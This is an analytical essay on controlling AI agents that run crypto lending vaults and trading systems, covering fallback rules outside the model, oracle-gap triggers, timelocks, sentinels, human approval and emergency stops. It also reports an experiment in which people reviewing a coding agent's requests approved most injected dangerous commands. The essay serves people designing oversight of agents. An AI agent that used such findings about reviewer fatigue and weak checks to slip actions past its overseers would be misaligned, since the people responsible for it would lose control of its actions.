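The idea comes from control engineering, where the computer scientist Lui Sha (2001) called it "using simplicity to control complexity". His Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which performs well but can't be fully verified, with a simple one that engineers have verified. If the complex controller endangers the system, the simple one takes over.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that engineers have proved correct:

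1. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter any item.
2. It checks that the result is in order, which takes little time.
3. If the result is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The final list is always correct, whatever the quality of the fast program. A person could even do the fast program's job.

An aircraft's computer often can't verify that a steering command is correct. Simplex therefore rejects any command that might take the aircraft outside safe bounds. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's complex controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a backup based on the older 747 can handle.

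No program can confirm that an agent's decision to lend is wise, but a curator can still ask whether the vault could recover from it. A fallback rule can't always move all the vault's money into cash, the obvious safe state. Suppose a vault has supplied $25 million of the $100 million in a market where 90 per cent of the money is on loan. Only $10 million is available, so the vault can immediately withdraw at most 40 per cent of what it supplied, even if no other lender wants to leave.

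Yurov advises curators to supply no more than 25 to 30 per cent of any market and to keep 5 to 15 per cent of the vault idle. They should also run simulations to check that the vault could leave its largest position within one to four hours. These precautions make a vault more likely to recover what it has already lent. Its fallback rule can reliably prevent further lending, but it can't guarantee that recovery, since borrowers decide when to repay.

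Sha requires that the complex component can't corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one acts in time and keeps working during the faults it is meant to handle. For a vault, this means the agent must not be able to edit the rule, and the rule must not rely only on the oracle whose failure it is supposed to detect.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found that none could halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven had released code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

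Wang and Saxena also recorded how three language models traded, then filled a simulated market with agents that traded the same way. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in a single order. Freezing orders through a rule outside the model prevented the crash, and so did hard loss limits. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline, so a firm can't rely on the exchange to stop its agents.

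### Choosing a trigger

| Trigger | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing price | No reading for two minutes | A brief outage at the data provider looks like a real failure |
| Stale price | The oracle's last update is more than an hour old | Some oracles normally update only once a day |
| Contradictory prices | The oracle differs by more than 2 per cent from the median of other sources | The other sources may be wrong, or an attacker may have moved them |
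| Unusual borrowing | Utilisation rises from 90 to 100 per cent in five minutes | Honest demand can do the same |
| Silent bot | No signal from the bot for ten minutes | A faulty bot may keep sending its signal |

An action should stop when data are missing. At Citigroup, missing data only changed the text of a warning, whereas a fallback rule would have cancelled the basket order.

In a collapse like Resolv's, the best trigger for a fixed rule is a gap between the oracle price and the market price. When Resolv collapsed, the oracle still gave a price, but the market price no longer matched it. Yurov suggests an alert when the gap exceeds 1 to 2 per cent. A borrowing rule that treated full utilisation as a warning would also have helped.

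Yurov recommends detecting a silent bot with a dead-man switch, which raises an alarm or freezes the system if the bot misses a scheduled task. An AI agent also needs to send a regular signal, because no transaction appears on the blockchain whether the agent has crashed or has correctly decided to do nothing.

### False alarms in the example vault

The hypothetical agent sends $2 million a minute to the eighth market after that market's collateral becomes worthless. Suppose a separate program checks every market once a minute and stops new lending to any market where the oracle's price and the traded price differ by more than 2 per cent on two successive readings. The second reading comes two minutes after the collapse, so the vault loses $4 million instead of $80 million. With the earlier rate limit also in place, it loses $1.1 million ($1 million + 2 × $50,000).

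The program makes one comparison a minute in each of eight markets, or 11,520 a day. If one in 10,000 is wrong, a rule that acts on a single reading halts lending by mistake about once a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of two in a row is 1 in 100 million, so a rule that requires two readings in a row halts lending by mistake about once in 24 years.

But errors in price data are often not independent. An outage can last several minutes, and a wrong price on a quiet exchange stays wrong until somebody trades. If only one false reading in ten is immediately followed by another, the vault has a false halt about every ten days. One faulty price source can also halt several markets at once.

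The value of waiting for a second reading depends on how soon lending can resume after a halt. Suppose the vault has the rate limit and faces two real failures a year. Waiting another minute costs $50,000 per failure, or $100,000 a year. Acting on a single reading avoids that cost but causes about 420 false halts a year. If each false halt leaves $10 million idle for an hour at 4 per cent annual interest, the lost interest totals about $19,000 a year, so acting on a single reading is cheaper. If each lasts a day, the total is about $460,000, so waiting is cheaper.

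A Morpho vault could easily face the longer delay, because lowering a cap to zero takes effect at once but raising it again has to wait for the timelock, which Yurov thinks should be at least 24 hours. The rule could instead block the agent's transfers in the software that submits them. This is quicker to reverse, but offers less protection against a thief who could bypass that software with the allocator's key.

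It would be safer to hand control back to the agent only when the two prices agree and the collateral still covers the market's loans. Price agreement alone is not enough, because the prices will agree again once the oracle has caught up with the collapse, and by then the market may be full of bad loans. The market will also offer a very high rate, so the agent may send in more money, and the vault will share the loss when somebody liquidates those loans. After a large gap between the prices, a person could check the collateral before lending resumes.

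### Hold, stop lending, withdraw or sell

Stopping new lending is the safest of the four actions, because a false alarm costs only some interest. Holding everything where it is also prevents withdrawals. That makes sense if all the vault's data are suspect, but not if one market is failing and still has cash.

Withdrawing early enough can save the vault's money. A false alarm costs the vault only a little interest, but it could start a run on a sound market if several vaults share the rule.

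Selling is the riskiest action because the vault can't reverse it, and a false alarm can lead it to sell a sound claim for far less than it is worth. A curator could therefore let one bad reading stop new lending, require several bad readings before a withdrawal, and leave sales to people.

### Rules that exist in DeFi

According to Chaos Labs, curators who use Morpho's Public Allocator can stop supply to a market when its oracle's price differs materially from the market price, and they can automate this. But each curator has to set it up. The program that protected kpk's vault in the Resolv collapse followed a similar rule.

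A program outside the blockchain can't stop an attack that finishes within one transaction. With a stolen key, an attacker can create tokens, deposit them as collateral and borrow against them before any bot sees the result. Yurov recommends putting some rules in the contracts themselves, such as a limit on borrowing per block and an automatic pause when something looks abnormal. He would have bots handle slower problems, such as a gradual fall in the price of a dollar-pegged token, and people handle unusual cases. He says the most resilient systems combine all three, but gives no examples.

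ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Permissionless SLL Withdrawals Smart Contracts* (2026) describes a fallback that the lender Spark built in case the program that handles large withdrawals stops working. Spark's savings vaults lend out most of their money and keep a small reserve. A depositor who wants more than the reserve files a request, and the program, called the planner, collects the money from Spark's investments. Without the fallback, the request would wait indefinitely if the planner stopped working.

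The backup lets depositors do the planner's job themselves in one transaction:

1. The depositor calls the contract and offers vault shares for redemption.
2. The contract checks that Spark has enabled the vault for this service, and that the shares' claimed value is below a preset ceiling.
3. If the vault lacks the cash, the contract takes it from Spark's central account. If that isn't enough, it withdraws the rest from an approved investment.
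4. The vault redeems the shares. The contract deducts a fixed penalty and pays the depositor what is left.

The contract does not check whether the planner is down. It does not need to, because depositors have no reason to pay the penalty while the ordinary service works. When the planner recovers, they return to the cheaper route, so the contract needs no separate rule for switching back. But the backup mainly helps large depositors. A $1,000 penalty would take 0.1 per cent of a $1 million withdrawal and 10 per cent of a $10,000 one.

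The backup also creates a new risk, because any depositor can now trigger a transfer from the central account to a vault, which only Spark's own operators could do before. The contract uses the vault's own records to decide how much to send, and doesn't compare that amount with what the central account owes the vault. If a fault made a vault overstate the value of its shares, the contract could send too much, though the preset ceiling on share value would limit the amount.

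ChainSecurity calls the rate limit on these transfers the only technical safeguard. At the time of the review, Spark had set the limit to "unlimited" for all four vaults, though it was expected to lower the limits before launch. But if a limit is low, someone willing to pay the penalty could use up the allowance and block other people's withdrawals. ChainSecurity found no serious faults in the code and rated its security as high, provided Spark configures it correctly.

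### Rules that sell into a falling market

A stop-loss order sells an asset automatically once its price has fallen by a set amount. Each sale lowers the price further, which can trigger more orders. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) models this with a moving average as the reference price. If *p* is the logarithm of the price and *p̄* is its reference level, then:

*τ* × (rate of change of *p̄*) = *p* − *p̄*

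drawdown = *p̄* − *p*

The constant *τ* sets how long past prices affect the reference. As the drawdown grows, a larger share of orders has triggered, so a sudden fall can start a chain of sales.

The same equations show that a slow collapse can fail to set off such a trigger. If *τ* is two hours and the price falls by 1 per cent an hour, the drawdown settles at about 2 per cent. A rule with a 5 per cent threshold would never be triggered, although the price would be down nearly 40 per cent after 50 hours. A vault's rule should therefore compare the market price with the oracle's price or a fixed starting value, as well as with a recent average.

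Exchanges closed positions on a large scale under fixed rules in the crypto crash of 10 October 2025. Many traders held perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet more money than they have on a price. A trader who puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 bet on a rising price loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls by 10 per cent. The exchange tries to close the position before then. If the price falls too fast, the loss exceeds $1,000 and somebody else has to cover the difference.

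The last resort is auto-deleveraging, in which the exchange closes winning traders' positions by a fixed rule and uses their profits to cover the shortfall. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) compares the exchange's role to that of a clearing house in traditional finance. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) reports that exchanges including Hyperliquid and Binance used such rules during the crash. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that the rule closed about $2.05 billion of positions at Hyperliquid alone that day, concentrated in about five minutes.

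That figure is the size of the positions, not the traders' losses. Still, the rule could harm careful traders. Suppose a trader owns $1 million of ether and has bet the same amount on a fall, so gains on one side offset losses on the other. The price drops 20 per cent, and the exchange closes the winning bet. If the price then drops another 10 per cent, the trader loses $80,000 with nothing to offset it.

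Having no rule might have been worse, because an exchange that can't cover its shortfall can't pay its winning traders in full. Hyperliquid had published its rule, so traders could have known about the risk, but few could have adjusted their other positions within five minutes.

### The rush to sell before a halt

A market-wide halt doesn't force anyone to sell, but investors who fear being locked in may sell before it begins. The best-known example is China in January 2016, when a new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and ended it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) reports that the first halt came at about 13:13 on 4 January, the rule's first day. Prices plunged again when trading resumed, and the market closed early. Three days later, according to CISI's *Circuit breakers*, the market was open for only 29 minutes.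 The authorities then abandoned the rule.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled the magnet effect, in which a trading halt can cause the fall it is meant to contain. Investors can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so they become less willing to own shares as one approaches. Prices must then drop further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer.

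The researchers then examined trading in American share-index futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that prices became more volatile and trading heavier as the market approached the threshold. This fits the model but doesn't prove that the halt was responsible, since volatility would probably also rise in a steep fall without one.

Other studies reached different conclusions. The World Federation of Exchanges, whose members operate such halts, studied the four American halts of March 2020 and found that traders held back just before them and that share returns stabilised afterward. The evidence from China is also mixed. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts delayed price discovery and increased volatility, whereas *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*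 reports no magnet effect between the two thresholds. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading became calmer as single shares approached their daily price limits.

The disagreement matters less for a rule that only stops new lending, because depositors can still withdraw whatever cash is available and have no extra reason to hurry. A rule that froze withdrawals would give them a reason to withdraw sooner, particularly if they could see that the freeze was about to be triggered.

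The Chinese halts also show the danger of a tight threshold. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, told Vereckey that a volatile market needs a wider threshold than a calm one, yet China's was narrower than America's 7 per cent. The invented vault's rule compares two prices for the same asset, so ordinary volatility shouldn't trigger it. But if the oracle updates only once an hour, the two prices could easily differ by 2 per cent on a turbulent day.

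### When others know the rule

Depositors can check a public rule, but attackers can study it too. Suppose the example vault takes its traded price from one exchange pool with $5 million on each side. In a standard pool, selling about $51,000 of the collateral token lowers the price by 2 per cent. If other traders push the price back up, the attacker loses about $500 before fees. Doing this twice, once for each reading, costs about $1,000.

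If the rule only stops new lending, the attacker gains little. If it triggers a sale of the vault's $10 million claim at 60 cents on the dollar, the attacker could buy the claim and make $4 million. Taking the median of several price sources would make the attack more expensive, but selling under a public rule would still be dangerous.

Attackers can profit from a predictable trade even if they didn't cause it. Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues (2026), in *The CoinAlg Bind*, simulated a trading algorithm on past data from a crypto exchange and gave it perfect knowledge of future prices. In one run, an attacker who could predict the algorithm's trades bought just before it did and sold just after, which cut the algorithm's profit by 27.6 per cent. In another run, the attacker knew only whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale, and the profit still fell by 17.8 per cent. No real trader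 has perfect knowledge of future prices, so the percentages wouldn't apply to a vault. But the algorithm lost some profit in all 3,072 combinations of settings the researchers tried.

Other vaults can copy a rule or follow its results. Allen and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI services on blockchains, where one contract pays for an answer and others can read it for free. If a vault pays for a good warning system and its withdrawals are public, rival curators can withdraw whenever it does. The first vault might still get out before them, but the rest would be competing for the same cash, as in the earlier example of joint selling.

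Randomness offers some protection. Fábrega and colleagues suggest varying the time of each trade, although an attacker in their simulations still made substantial profits when trading times were secret. In a failing market, a random delay before a vault withdraws its funds could also cost more than it saves. Randomising the exact second of each price check would be safer, and would make it harder for an attacker to distort the price at the right moment.

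A curator could also keep the threshold secret, but depositors would then have to trust that a sensible one exists. Like the outsiders in the Slope2 dispute, they couldn't tell whether the program had followed its rule.

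## Human veto

A fixed rule reacts only to conditions that somebody thought of in advance. Anything else needs a person, and how much a person can prevent depends on when they step in:

- With prior approval, nothing happens until a person says yes.
- With a veto, the action goes ahead after a delay unless a person says no.
- With an emergency stop, the action has already begun and a person halts it.

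The difference is greatest when nobody is awake. Suppose the collateral in the invented vault's eighth market fails at 2 a.m., the curator sleeps until 8 a.m., and no other guardrail applies. The agent tries to send the market $2 million every minute.

| Arrangement | If nobody answers | The vault at 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The request waits | No new money lost, and about 360 requests waiting |
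| Veto with a 30-minute delay | The transfer goes ahead | All $100 million gone by about 3:20 |
| Emergency stop | The transfers continue | All $100 million gone by about 2:50 |

Only prior approval protects depositors here, but it also delays the agent's correct decisions. If the vault already had $10 million in the market and the agent asked to withdraw it while cash was still available, that request would also wait until morning, and other lenders would take the cash. A curator can avoid this by requiring approval only for actions that add risk.

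### How a Morpho vault delays a change

Morpho's second-version vaults make the same distinction. Changes that add risk have to wait, while changes that reduce it take effect at once. Suppose the invented vault's curator, on the agent's advice, wants to raise the eighth market's cap from 10 to 30 per cent. Morpho's *Timelock* and Morpho's *Act as a Sentinel in the Curator App* describe what follows:

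1. The curator submits the exact change to the vault's contract. Anyone can now read it, but nobody can carry it out.
2. The waiting period for that kind of change begins.
3. A sentinel checks which function the change would call, with what figures, and when it could take effect.
4. If something is wrong, the sentinel cancels the change with one transaction.
5. If nobody cancels it, anyone may carry it out once the wait is over.

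An agent that holds only the allocator's role can't take the first step. A sentinel can only reduce risk, so a curator can hand out that role freely. Gauntlet suggests appointing several sentinels in different time zones, which would help when the curator is asleep.

The curator sets a separate delay for each kind of change. Morpho's *Timelocks* shows that one live vault, Paypal USD Main, has a three-day delay for raising a cap and none for appointing an allocator. That vault's curator could therefore give the allocator's role to an AI agent without any warning to depositors. The zero delay also lets the curator dismiss a faulty agent immediately, but a sentinel can already stop an allocator from lending by setting the caps to zero, so a delay of a day or two on new allocators would reduce safety only slightly.

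The curator must wait out a delay before shortening it. Otherwise, a thief with the curator's key could cut every delay to zero and then do anything the curator can.

Depositors can hold a veto as well. The curation firm Steakhouse Financial controls its Morpho vaults through its own contract, which lets guardians cancel pending changes. According to the firm's *Supervisor v2*, the default guardian of a public vault is an organisation of its depositors, who vote in proportion to their shares. A guardian can also cancel a guardian's removal, apparently including its own, so anyone who captured the role could block changes for a long time.

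### When a veto comes in time

A veto works only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to cancel < delay

Cancelling takes seconds when one key is enough, so noticing the bad change and deciding to cancel it usually matter most. Suppose someone submits a bad change at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody works weekends. With a 24-hour delay, the minimum Yurov recommends, the change can take effect on Saturday evening before anyone has seen it. Morpho lists vaults on its website only if their delay is at least 72 hours. With that delay, the change would take effect at 6 p.m. on Monday at the earliest, so staff would have a working day to cancel it unless Monday is a holiday.

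The more signatures a veto needs, the longer the delay has to be. At ENS, which runs a naming system for blockchain addresses, five of eight council members must sign to cancel a malicious proposal, and they have two days to do it. Five people can probably be reached in two days, but not in ten minutes.

Ordinary reallocations between approved markets take effect without delay, so nobody has time to veto them. All 40 transfers that cost the hypothetical vault $80 million were of this kind.

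### One reviewer and 1,440 proposals

The curator could set the software that submits transfers to delay each one, giving a reviewer time to veto it. But the agent proposes one transfer a minute, or 1,440 a day, and a reviewer who spends two minutes on each gets through only 240 in an eight-hour shift. The other 1,200 would go ahead unread, whereas a rule requiring prior approval would stop them.

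Reading them all would take 48 hours of work a day, or six eight-hour shifts. Covering those shifts every day would take nine people working five days a week, not counting cover for holidays and illness. At $100,000 each, they would cost $900,000 a year. The vault earns $4 million a year at 4 per cent interest, and a curator who keeps a tenth of that receives $400,000.

Review would take less work if the agent submitted one plan an hour, stating how much to hold in each of the eight markets. The reviewer would then check eight figures instead of 60 transfers. The delay would cost little, since the vault would lose about $57 if the whole $100 million spent half an hour at a rate one percentage point below what was available. The reviewer would still need a market price from a source other than the oracle.

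### How well people check what agents ask

The best recent figures come from programming. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, lets an agent write and run software, and traditionally asked the user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93 per cent. The rise could mean that the agent made fewer bad requests rather than that users became more careless. But 62 per cent of users had at some point turned the checks off or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

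An approval rate also can't show how many dangerous requests people approved, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran.

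Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated AI check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share caught only to 89.6 per cent.

The experiment does not establish automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion because it comes from a machine. That would have required a comparison group reviewing the same commands from a human colleague. The testers may instead have been tired or bored, and they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the automated check that did so well. Still, the drop during long sessions is a concern for anyone who plans to have one person read 240 transfers a day.

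If a vault's reviewer caught 13.6 per cent of bad transfers, judging each one independently, about six would go through before the first refusal, at a cost of $13 million. But the transfers to the eighth market all look alike, so a reviewer who approved the first for a poor reason would probably approve the rest.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. A rejection may reflect taste as much as a mistake, but it suggests that the user read the plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

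Careful reviewers can also be deceived. In the 2025 theft from the crypto exchange Bybit, signers approved a transaction that their screens described falsely. *Timelock Configuration* (Patka, Arone and colleagues) points out that a timelock gives people a last chance to read the transaction and cancel it, because the full transaction is public after they sign. This check works best if a different person does it on a different device.

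Requiring more signatures does not help if an attacker controls the signers' powers. In April 2026, the DeFi project Drift lost about $280 million after someone took over its security council's administrative powers, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026).

### Where approval belongs

With the fixed rule and the rate limit from the earlier examples, a failure in the eighth market costs the invented vault about $1.1 million. If there are two such failures a year, reviewers who read every transfer could save at most $2.2 million. At the testers' rate of 13.6 per cent, the reviewers would save about $300,000, a third of the cost of employing them.

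The calculation gives a different result for the higher cap. Raising it from 10 to 30 per cent puts another $20 million at risk. A vault makes few such changes, so a reviewer can spend a whole day on each, at a cost of about $400. If the market pays one percentage point a year more than the alternative, a three-day wait costs another $1,600. The review pays for itself if it prevents one total loss in about 10,000 such decisions.

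Approval therefore belongs where decisions are rare, large or hard to reverse. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends a similar division to companies that build agents. An agent acts alone when the risk is low and the action reversible, tells an operator when the risk is medium, and waits for approval when the risk is high or the action irreversible. For the invented vault, that could mean:

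| Proposal | What a person does |
|---|---|
| Withdraw from a market or lower a cap | Hears about it afterwards |
| Ordinary transfer within the caps and rate limits | Checks an hourly plan or a sample |
| Sell a claim at a discount | Approves it before a deadline |
| Add a market or raise a cap | Approves it, after which others can veto it during a public delay |
| Change the strategy, model or prompt | Approves it after tests, with a delay before it goes live |

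Morpho's contracts can't enforce the delay in the last row, because they don't record which model or prompt an allocator uses. The curator would have to build that delay into its own procedures. This would be worth doing, since moving one sentence in a prompt changed how the memecoin agents reasoned.

AWS warns that an agent may stall indefinitely if its reviewers are away and the request has no time limit. For a vault, a request to add risk should expire if no one answers it in time. AWS also describes standing approvals, where a person approves a type of action once and later actions of that type skip review. It considers them useful for routine work, but the person has to decide before those later actions come up. Gauntlet's standing permission for automatic transfers was still in force after Resolv's tokens collapsed, so such an approval should at least expire after a set time or end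 when the collateral's price moves sharply.

### Three hours to stop Resolv

If nobody vetoes an action in time, the emergency stop is the only safeguard left. OAK Research notes that Resolv's emergency stop needed four signatures, while creating new tokens needed only one key.

Resolv paused its contracts at 05:16 UTC, almost three hours after the thief's first transaction. Accounts of Resolv's own post-mortem differ on when monitoring flagged the transaction. index.vn's *How Resolv Lost $25 Million* says within about an hour, while Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv's $25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack* says in real time.

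c4lvin puts the time spent collecting signatures at about an hour, counted from when someone submitted the pause for signing. That must have been at about 04:15. The signatures therefore explain only about a third of the delay. Even if one signature had been enough, the pause would have come nearly two hours after the theft began. Resolv spent the rest of the time noticing the attack and preparing a response, which included working out how the thief had got in.

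An earlier pause might have prevented part of the theft. Live Bitcoin News reports that the last 30 million tokens were created at 03:41, which would have left 80 minutes to prevent their creation. Other accounts say they were created about nine minutes after the first tokens, too soon for almost any human response.

The tracking group Yields and More proposed letting a single signature pause a protocol and giving that power to as many team members as possible. If each of four people has a 70 per cent chance of answering within 15 minutes at night, independently of the others, there is a 24 per cent chance that all four answer and a 99 per cent chance that at least one does. Requiring only one signature also makes false stops more likely, because any one of the four can make a mistake or lose a key. A protocol can limit the damage by requiring one signature to stop and several to restart.

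### Stopping a Morpho vault

A Morpho sentinel, acting alone, can use emergency controls to close the vault to new deposits, remove one market, or lock down the whole vault. These controls can't recover money that borrowers have already taken.

Because interest on a bad loan keeps inflating the share price, Morpho's *Emergency Procedures (Vaults V2)* advises setting the market's caps to zero, then freezing the growth of the share price, and only then moving the available cash out of the market. A sentinel can set the caps to zero and move the cash, but only an allocator can freeze the growth. In an agent-run vault, the allocator is the agent, so the curator should give a person an allocator's key as well.

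False alarms are fairly cheap. Suppose a sentinel locks down the hypothetical vault by mistake, and raising the caps again takes three days. If all $100 million sits idle for those three days, depositors lose about $33,000 in interest at 4 per cent. If a lockdown would save $10 million in a real failure, it is worth ordering whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 1 in 300. A thief with a sentinel's key could lock down the vault deliberately or keep cancelling good proposals, but couldn't take the money. The owner can dismiss the sentinel at once.

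### Breeden's speech and Gauntlet's rule

On 30 June 2026, Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, told a European Central Bank forum that keeping a person in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". She reasoned that until recently AI systems mostly made recommendations and people carried them out, but companies are now automating that last step. A customer could, for example, tell an agent to refill the fridge or book a holiday, and the agent would pay. She expects finance to operate more autonomously, and at greater scale and speed. Existing rules did not anticipate such agents, and she said that better governance and accountability arrangements "may be needed".

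Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift because the Bank had said for years that existing rules were enough. But Breeden acknowledged in the speech that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

Breeden suggested studying kill switches that could limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to simulate how AI agents behave as a group, and she said this work could explore whether such a switch is necessary. As an emergency stop, it would act only after prices had begun to fall, and it would halt sound trading along with the faulty agents. But a firm can switch off only its own agent, while a market-wide switch could also stop the hundreds of others selling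 at the same time. Vault lending has no authority that could do this for every vault, so each would depend on its own sentinel.

Gauntlet's rule that every consequential action needs several signers is compatible with Breeden's doubt, which is about *all* actions. A firm can follow the rule as long as consequential actions are few. Aria's 61 adopted code changes, for example, came to about one every three days, which is infrequent enough that nobody would need to rush the decisions.

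The rule will be harder to keep as the agent's work grows. He and Chitra say that Aria lets Gauntlet cover more markets without adding staff in proportion, while every consequential decision still goes to a person. If twice as many markets produce twice as many such decisions, the same staff will have half as long for each one. Gauntlet seems to expect this, since its long-term plan is for people to set goals and risk policy and handle unusual events while agents do the daily work. That would bring its position close to Breeden's.

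### What delay and review cost

A delay can also hold up a repair, as it did at the lending protocol Moonwell in February 2026. A faulty price source valued cbETH, a token that represents staked ether, at just above $1 instead of more than $2,000, so liquidators could repay about $1 of debt and take a whole token. According to Cryptonewz (2026), Moonwell cut its caps within minutes, but correcting the price required a vote and then a five-day wait. MEXC reports that about 181 borrowers lost $2.68 million. The wait probably caused only part of that loss, because liquidation bots acted quickly at the start.

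People had also approved the faulty code. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that it credited an AI model as co-author and passed automated checks, human review and a vote. The five-day delay was meant for this kind of change, but it helps only if someone finds the error before the delay ends. If nobody does, the same rule also delays the correction. Exempting all price changes from the delay would be dangerous, because a contract can't easily tell a corrected price from a manipulated one. A narrower power to pause liquidations would have let Moonwell contain the damage while it waited.

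A month later, someone spent about $1,800 on votes for a Moonwell proposal that put more than $1 million at risk, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack*. The proposal quickly reached the required turnout, but voting stayed open for days, which gave opponents time to organise, and most votes were soon against it. An emergency group could also have stepped in before the attacker gained control.

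A public delay lets other traders see what a vault is about to do. If a vault had to announce three days ahead that it was leaving a market, other lenders would withdraw the available cash first. Morpho avoids this by letting withdrawals and lower caps take effect immediately. Announcing an increase gives traders less useful information, though a borrower who knows that $20 million is coming may wait for the lower rate it will bring.

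Review can also shift blame to someone who had no real chance to prevent the loss. Suppose the invented vault requires prior approval for every transfer, and one person is on duty when the eighth market fails. In 40 minutes, that person approves 20 transfers worth a total of $40 million. The loss would be twice as large without a reviewer, but only because review slows the agent down. The log records all 20 approvals under the reviewer's name, even though each request showed an approved market, a normal oracle price and the best yield on offer.

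AWS recommends logging reviewers' decisions for audit. If the log records only approvals, an investigator may conclude that the reviewer was careless, when in fact the curator had allowed two minutes per transfer and not shown the market price. A useful log would also record what the reviewer could see, how long the queue was, and whether the reviewer could realistically refuse a transfer.
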